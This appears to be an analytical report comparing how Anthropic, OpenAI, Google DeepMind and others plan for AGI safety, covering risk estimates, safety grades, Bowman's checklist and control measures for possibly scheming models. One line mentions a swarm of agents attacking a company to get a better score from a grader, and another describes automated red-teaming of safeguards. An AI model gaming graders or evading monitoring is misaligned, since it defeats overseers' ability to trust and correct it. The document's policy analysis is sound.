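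By early 2025 some researchers thought AGI might be two or three years away, and asked what a developer would do if they were right. They considered a developer that expects AGI by 2027 and will follow any safety plan that delays it by no more than three months. A minimal plan would be to keep the AI's reasoning readable, monitor the AI closely, build safeguards that would hold even if it were scheming, and stop anyone from stealing it. The developer would then use the AI to do a century of human safety research in less than a year. The researchers thought this plan was far from adequate and hoped that developers had better ones. They asked developers to publish their plans, without the secret parts, so that others could find the mistakes.

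Critics also want to know what a company would do with an AGI once it was safe. The company could promise to solve AI safety and leave the rest to a democratic process, but the solution might take years, and another developer could build a superintelligence in the meantime. A fuller plan would be to build AI systems trustworthy enough for people to rely on their judgement, assume that this takes five to ten years after AGI, and persuade the American government to stop anyone from building a superintelligence before then. People could see if any part of that plan turned out to be wrong. For example, the plan would have failed if AGI arrived and no government was willing to enforce the wait.

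The companies' statements of late 2026 have not satisfied these critics. Lifland calls the plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous" and doubts that they will produce a reliable way to align superintelligence within a year or two. Some people inside the companies seem to agree. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, said there was no plan. The article paraphrases him, and he may have meant only that nobody has a plan for the hardest part of the problem.

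### The risk nobody has added up

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), written for MIRI by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes the most detailed version of the charge. It examines the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five companies listed dangers they could foresee and named safeguards for them, but none said how much total risk it would accept or how it would estimate that total.

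A list of known dangers leaves out the chance that the company has overlooked one, that its tests miss one, or that its safeguards fail. Suppose a new model has a dangerous ability. To use invented figures, there is a 5% chance that nobody thought to test for it, a 10% chance that the test misses it, and a 10% chance that the safeguards fail even though the company has found it. All three steps work 77% of the time (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the public would be unprotected in 23% of such cases, even though a company that discussed each step separately could make all three sound reassuring.

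In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand that danger well enough. It also promised to make a convincing case that it had overlooked no substantial threat. Collman and colleagues object that not understanding a danger is no reason to think it small. They also note that Anthropic had removed an earlier promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

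They want companies to publish numbers, even rough ones, as NASA does for the chance of a catastrophic failure. AI developers can't currently estimate risk as well as NASA, which can draw on earlier flights and tests of individual parts, because nobody has any record of superintelligences to learn from. If a company published a figure of 2%, it might be only a guess that looks like a measurement. But even from a guess, people would learn how much danger the company believes it is imposing on them. When Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", he could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million, and many people would accept only the second.

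Collman and his co-authors read older frameworks, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced theirs. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals last updated in October 2026, Anthropic judges the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its current models to be "very low (though not negligible)". This is part of what the critics asked for, but the estimate is in words rather than numbers, and Anthropic gives none for the stronger models that its strategy is about.

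### Grades for existential safety

The Future of Life Institute publishes a report card on AI companies about twice a year. In the edition of December 2025, it gave eight companies Ds and Fs for "existential safety" and said that none had a plan for safe superintelligence, according to Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card* (2025). The latest edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and covers nine companies:

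| Company | Overall grade | Existential safety | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains how the institute sets the grades. Seven outside reviewers mark each company on 37 indicators in six categories. Four of the indicators cover existential safety. The reviewers rely mostly on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, and use the survey to fill gaps. They credited the companies for interpretability research, monitoring chains of thought and provisions against losing control of AI. But they found the efforts as a whole "entirely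 inadequate", according to the report as quoted in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

A company with an excellent secret plan would do badly in this index, since the reviewers can't credit what they haven't seen. Undisclosed plans don't fully explain the low grades, because Meta and Z.ai answered the survey and still got an F. The grades also depend on what the reviewers think is adequate. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and according to its page on the index, one reviewer initiated a well-known public statement on extinction risk from AI. Mistral objected that the framework does not suit a company that publishes its models for anyone to download.

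The index therefore measures how far each company has convinced worried experts that it is prepared, not how likely a catastrophe is. A D+ for both Anthropic and OpenAI doesn't mean they are equally dangerous. The reviewers also finished before the attack on Hugging Face and the proposals that Amodei and Altman made that autumn.

### Which gaps the companies can defend

Anthropic wrote in its 2023 essay that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. No plan written then could have anticipated much of what has happened since, such as a swarm of agents attacking a company to get a better score from a grader. A developer that had fixed its whole research programme in 2023 would have had to discard most of it. This is a good reason for a company not to say which experiments it will run in 2028. But it can still say what its research is meant to achieve and who has the authority to halt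 or scale back the work, even if its plans change.

Developers also argue that nobody can name the right safety method beforehand, because people have to find it by trial and error. Medical researchers don't know whether a new drug will work either, but before a trial begins they write down what they will measure and what would make them stop. A developer that can't say how it will align a superintelligence could also say which test results would make it stop trying.

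Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic will delay pretraining beyond January if it decides then that its safety and security have not improved enough. Anthropic has not published what would count as enough. Tech Trenches complains that the pause lasts until Anthropic is satisfied, by a standard Anthropic sets itself. If the company wrote down its standard now, even in a sealed document that METR could open in January, it could not lower the standard to fit the result.

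The need for secrecy is a stronger defence for leaving out some details. Describing exactly how a company protects its models would help thieves, and publishing its best research would help rivals. If it published its safety tests, the next model might learn to recognise them. Examiners deal with a similar problem by publishing the pass mark but not the questions. A company can also let some people check its plan without making all of it public. Anthropic removes sensitive passages from its public roadmap but gives the full text to all its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the board from outside the normal management.

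Openness is hardest for a company that intends to use its lead to stop its rivals. Announcing this would give them the reasons to hurry that Critch described, but if the company kept quiet, the public would be funding and tolerating the project without knowing its purpose. A company with no such intention can avoid the problem by saying what it would do with a lead.

OpenAI offers a more principled reason for not specifying how its plan ends. It says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and NDTV Profit quotes Altman calling his proposal "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot". It would be more alarming if a private company had already decided everyone's future. But OpenAI could still name the institution it thinks should decide, and say what it will do if its systems are ready before that institution is.

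### Bowman's checklist

The most complete account of what Anthropic would have to do is *The Checklist* (Bowman, 2024). Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, describes his own view in it with the company's permission. He warns that the piece does not commit Anthropic to anything and that most of his colleagues would disagree with some of it.

Bowman divides the work into three "chapters" according to how strong the company's best models are. The first is preparation. The second is making the AI do "our homework". At this stage, AI could replace a person in any remote job, including AI research, but people can still roughly follow what it does. By the third, the models are broadly superhuman and act too fast for people to keep up.

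Most of the tasks belong to the first chapter. Bowman thinks that staying close to the frontier is perhaps the top priority, within strict safety limits, since a company that falls behind loses most of its chance to contribute. Anthropic should also:

- align its first AI researchers well enough to get a lot of useful work from them, while accepting some remaining risk;
- surround them with safeguards that would prevent serious harm even if they tried to cause it;
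- learn to make safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use;
- prepare its finances and staff for a pause that could last indefinitely.

The standard is much higher for entering the third chapter. By then, Bowman writes, developers must have completely solved the core problems of alignment, or something almost as hard, such as making an AI that reliably lets people correct it. This is much clearer than a promise to be careful, and a developer could fail to meet it. But he doesn't say what evidence would show that the problem was solved. He also warns that the second chapter may end abruptly if AI begins to improve itself very fast, so a developer might reach this deadline unexpectedly. It would then have to rely on the pause it had prepared for, and Anthropic has since given up its pledge to pause alone in a close race.

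Bowman deliberately left the list for the third chapter empty. He thinks that if the company has done its job, governments and other institutions will be making the big decisions by then. If the company still has to make them, its main aim should be to hand them over to institutions with democratic legitimacy and enough wisdom to decide well. He accepts that such institutions may not exist yet, in which case his plan depends on someone else creating them.

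Bowman sees a similar gap much earlier. Anthropic's board makes the final decision on a new frontier model, and he thinks outsiders will trust that decision only if respected independent organisations judge the safety case. He called the lack of such organisations the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic could not fix directly, because a company cannot set up its own independent judge. METR's staff now do part of this work inside Anthropic, but they cannot veto anything.

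### A plan for a company that does not exist

Josh Clymer, another safety researcher, showed in 2025 that it is possible to describe how a plan could end without revealing secrets. He wrote a plan for a fictional developer, Magma, which starts behind or level with its competitors and wants to reduce extreme risks. Magma scales up quickly until AI noticeably speeds up its research, then puts much more of its effort into safety.

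Clymer gives Magma's story three possible endings. Magma may develop AI that is trustworthy enough to replace its human researchers in safety work. It may help bring about a long pause that other developers join. Or it may stop competing and let others overtake it, because continuing would do more harm.

Real companies discuss the last ending least. OpenAI's Charter includes a version of it, and Amodei's promise to stop implies another, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has described how it would close its frontier work. Staff could immediately leave for a rival and take their knowledge with them. The company would also have to decide what to do with its models and what its customers and shareholders would get.

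Magma, a fictional company, has an easier time than a real one because it has no shareholders to sue it and its author can choose which problems it meets. Its three endings are still useful for comparing real plans, since a reader can ask which ending a company is trying to reach and what would make it switch to another.

### What Google DeepMind assumes

Google DeepMind set out its technical strategy in April 2025 in a long paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The paper begins with the company's assumptions. Google DeepMind expected AI to keep improving through roughly the present methods, without stopping at human level, and thought very capable AI was plausible by 2030. It allowed for AI speeding up AI research, and assumed that capabilities would rise fairly smoothly with computing power and effort.

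The strategy has two defences against misalignment. The developer first tries to train the model to be aligned, using the kind of scalable oversight that OpenAI's Superalignment team planned. In case that fails, the developer also treats the model as untrusted, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

These assumptions make the approach easier to test than most. If a new model turned out to be far more capable than its computing power suggested, Google DeepMind would know that one of its assumptions was false and that practice on weaker models might not have prepared the company for it. Collman and colleagues welcomed this openness but did not think the paper fixed the basic flaws in the company's approach.

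The paper covers people misusing AI and AI pursuing the wrong goals. It deliberately leaves out dangers that arise from many companies and countries acting at once with no single one at fault, which is a sensible limit for a technical paper. A race is one of these dangers, so the paper doesn't address whether a careful developer speeds it up, or what Google DeepMind would do if a rival were about to deploy something unsafe.

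### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic's roadmap comes closest to being a plan that outsiders can judge. The company lists goals with target dates and keeps a public log of those it has met, moved or dropped. It hopes that the dates will force its departments to cooperate and that other developers will copy the practice.

The log for October 2026 contains a clear success. Anthropic had aimed to build, by January 2027, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards. It tested the system against outsiders who had competed for rewards to get past its protections on biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human entry on all eight questions under each of three versions of the protections, and it took a day or two instead of weeks or months. Anthropic set and marked the test itself, but it had said beforehand what would count as success.

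It was harder to judge whether the company had met another goal, which was to try out an extremely secure research environment cut off from outside networks. The company moved the first deadline from May to the end of September, then reported in October that it had "broadly" achieved the substance of the goal. It had built prototypes to find out how much such an environment would slow its researchers down, but had done little work on the accompanying physical security.

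In the same update, Anthropic retired its only alignment goal, which concerned keeping Claude faithful to its "constitution", the document that describes how it should behave. The company had met several parts of the goal. But it had tested its own alignment arguments less extensively than it intended, and had stopped one routine check on its training data because it found nothing that other reviews had missed. Anthropic says it is thinking about which alignment goals would be most useful and will publish more.

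Dropping a check that finds nothing may be reasonable, and Anthropic's alignment work continues without an entry on this list. But the company thinks it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate, or at least dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields that include AI itself. The roadmap now has no dated alignment goal that Anthropic must meet before then.

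Anthropic's security plan has a similar problem. The company wants to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. If automated research arrived in February, most of the improvements might come after the models they are supposed to protect.

Anthropic has also promised a proposal on embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026. By 15 January 2027 it will publish either a policy for controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one. Outsiders can easily check whether it meets these deadlines, but publishing good policy papers on time would not necessarily make any model safer.

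### The three leading developers compared

The table lists what each company has said it will do as AI becomes able to take over AI research or exceed human abilities generally. It omits ordinary pre-release checks unless a company has published nothing else. Google DeepMind's entries come from its 2025 paper and its February 2025 framework, which it has since revised, so some details may have changed.

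| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What capability triggers the plan? | AI that could fully automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams | Thresholds based partly on perplexity; values not stated | "Critical capability levels", including reasoning that could undermine human control |
| What is the AI then used for? | Security, safety and alignment work first, then building new models after a wait | AI research in general, including alignment and monitoring; defences against other AI | Helping people judge and monitor other AI systems |
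| What evidence of safety does the company require? | Risk reports and alignment assessments; the standard for superintelligence is not stated | Good enough monitoring at the first threshold; how good is not stated | A safety case for each level reached; the pass mark is not stated |
| How much time does safety need? | Amodei hopes to gain a year or two; the total is not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
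| Who authorises the next step? | Anthropic; under the law Amodei wants, an agency could refuse | OpenAI for now; not stated for the proposed standards | A governance body within the company |
| What is done about other developers? | Example, published methods and legislation | Common standards; penalties not stated | Recommends similar protections to the industry |
| When would it stop? | If it came to believe that AI could not be built safely; the evidence is not stated | If going on would surrender human control; the evidence is not stated | Withholds general release without an adequate safety case; permanent stop not stated |
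| What ends the danger? | Not stated | Not stated; limits would loosen as confidence grew | Not stated |

The companies' plans are most specific about what each company can do soon and on its own. They are understandably vaguer about steps that depend on governments and rivals, but those steps determine whether one company's safe model protects anyone from another company's unsafe one.

Amodei is more specific than the others about who should have authority. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* contrasts his request for an agency that could block dangerous models with OpenAI's statement, which gives the government no particular role. But Amodei wants the agency to decide how capable a company's models must be before his law would apply to it. That may be wise, since experts could adjust the threshold as AI changes, but it means nobody can yet tell which companies the law would slow down.

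All three leave the last row almost blank. Some gaps are excusable, because no company can know what the world will look like when superintelligence is possible, but each could say which ending it is working towards. If Anthropic expects better safety methods to spread until every developer is careful, it could say how it would tell that this was happening too slowly. If it expects governments to take over, its six-week delays matter less than whether any government is preparing to do so.

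The row on time also affects what the companies ask of everyone else. Amodei and Altman both want limits on the whole industry, and Lifland thinks safety needs many years. Unless the companies say how long they think the work will take, legislators can't tell whether a wait of 60 to 90 days is a useful start or far too short.

### Rules that would bind a sceptic

Bowman proposes judging a safety policy by what he calls the LeCun Test, after Yann LeCun, a leading AI scientist who has long dismissed fears of AI catastrophe. A policy is written well enough if another developer that adopted it as binding would behave safely, or at least fail where everyone can see, even with someone in charge who thought worries about AGI were mostly nonsense.

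Anthropic's roadmap does fairly well on the second part, because a sceptical manager who missed a deadline would have to record it, but the same manager could retire the alignment goal without replacing it. Amodei's promise to stop does much worse, because it takes effect only if the company comes to believe that AI cannot be built safely, which a sceptic would never believe. OpenAI's promise never to surrender human control has the same weakness, unless somebody else decides when control is at risk.

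Meta and xAI both got an F for existential safety, and neither has published a plan for superintelligence as developed as even the incomplete ones in the table. In February 2025, both companies issued frameworks in which they mostly set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promise safeguards once a model reaches them. Meta's framework focuses on what a malicious person could do with a model, which leaves out most of what could go wrong if the model itself had the wrong goals.

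Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments from every frontier company. thezvi supports this but doubts that anyone could specify a report that Meta or xAI could not easily game. He adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game one too. He also says Anthropic already has both a framework it wrote to comply with California's law and a scaling policy it treats as its real framework.
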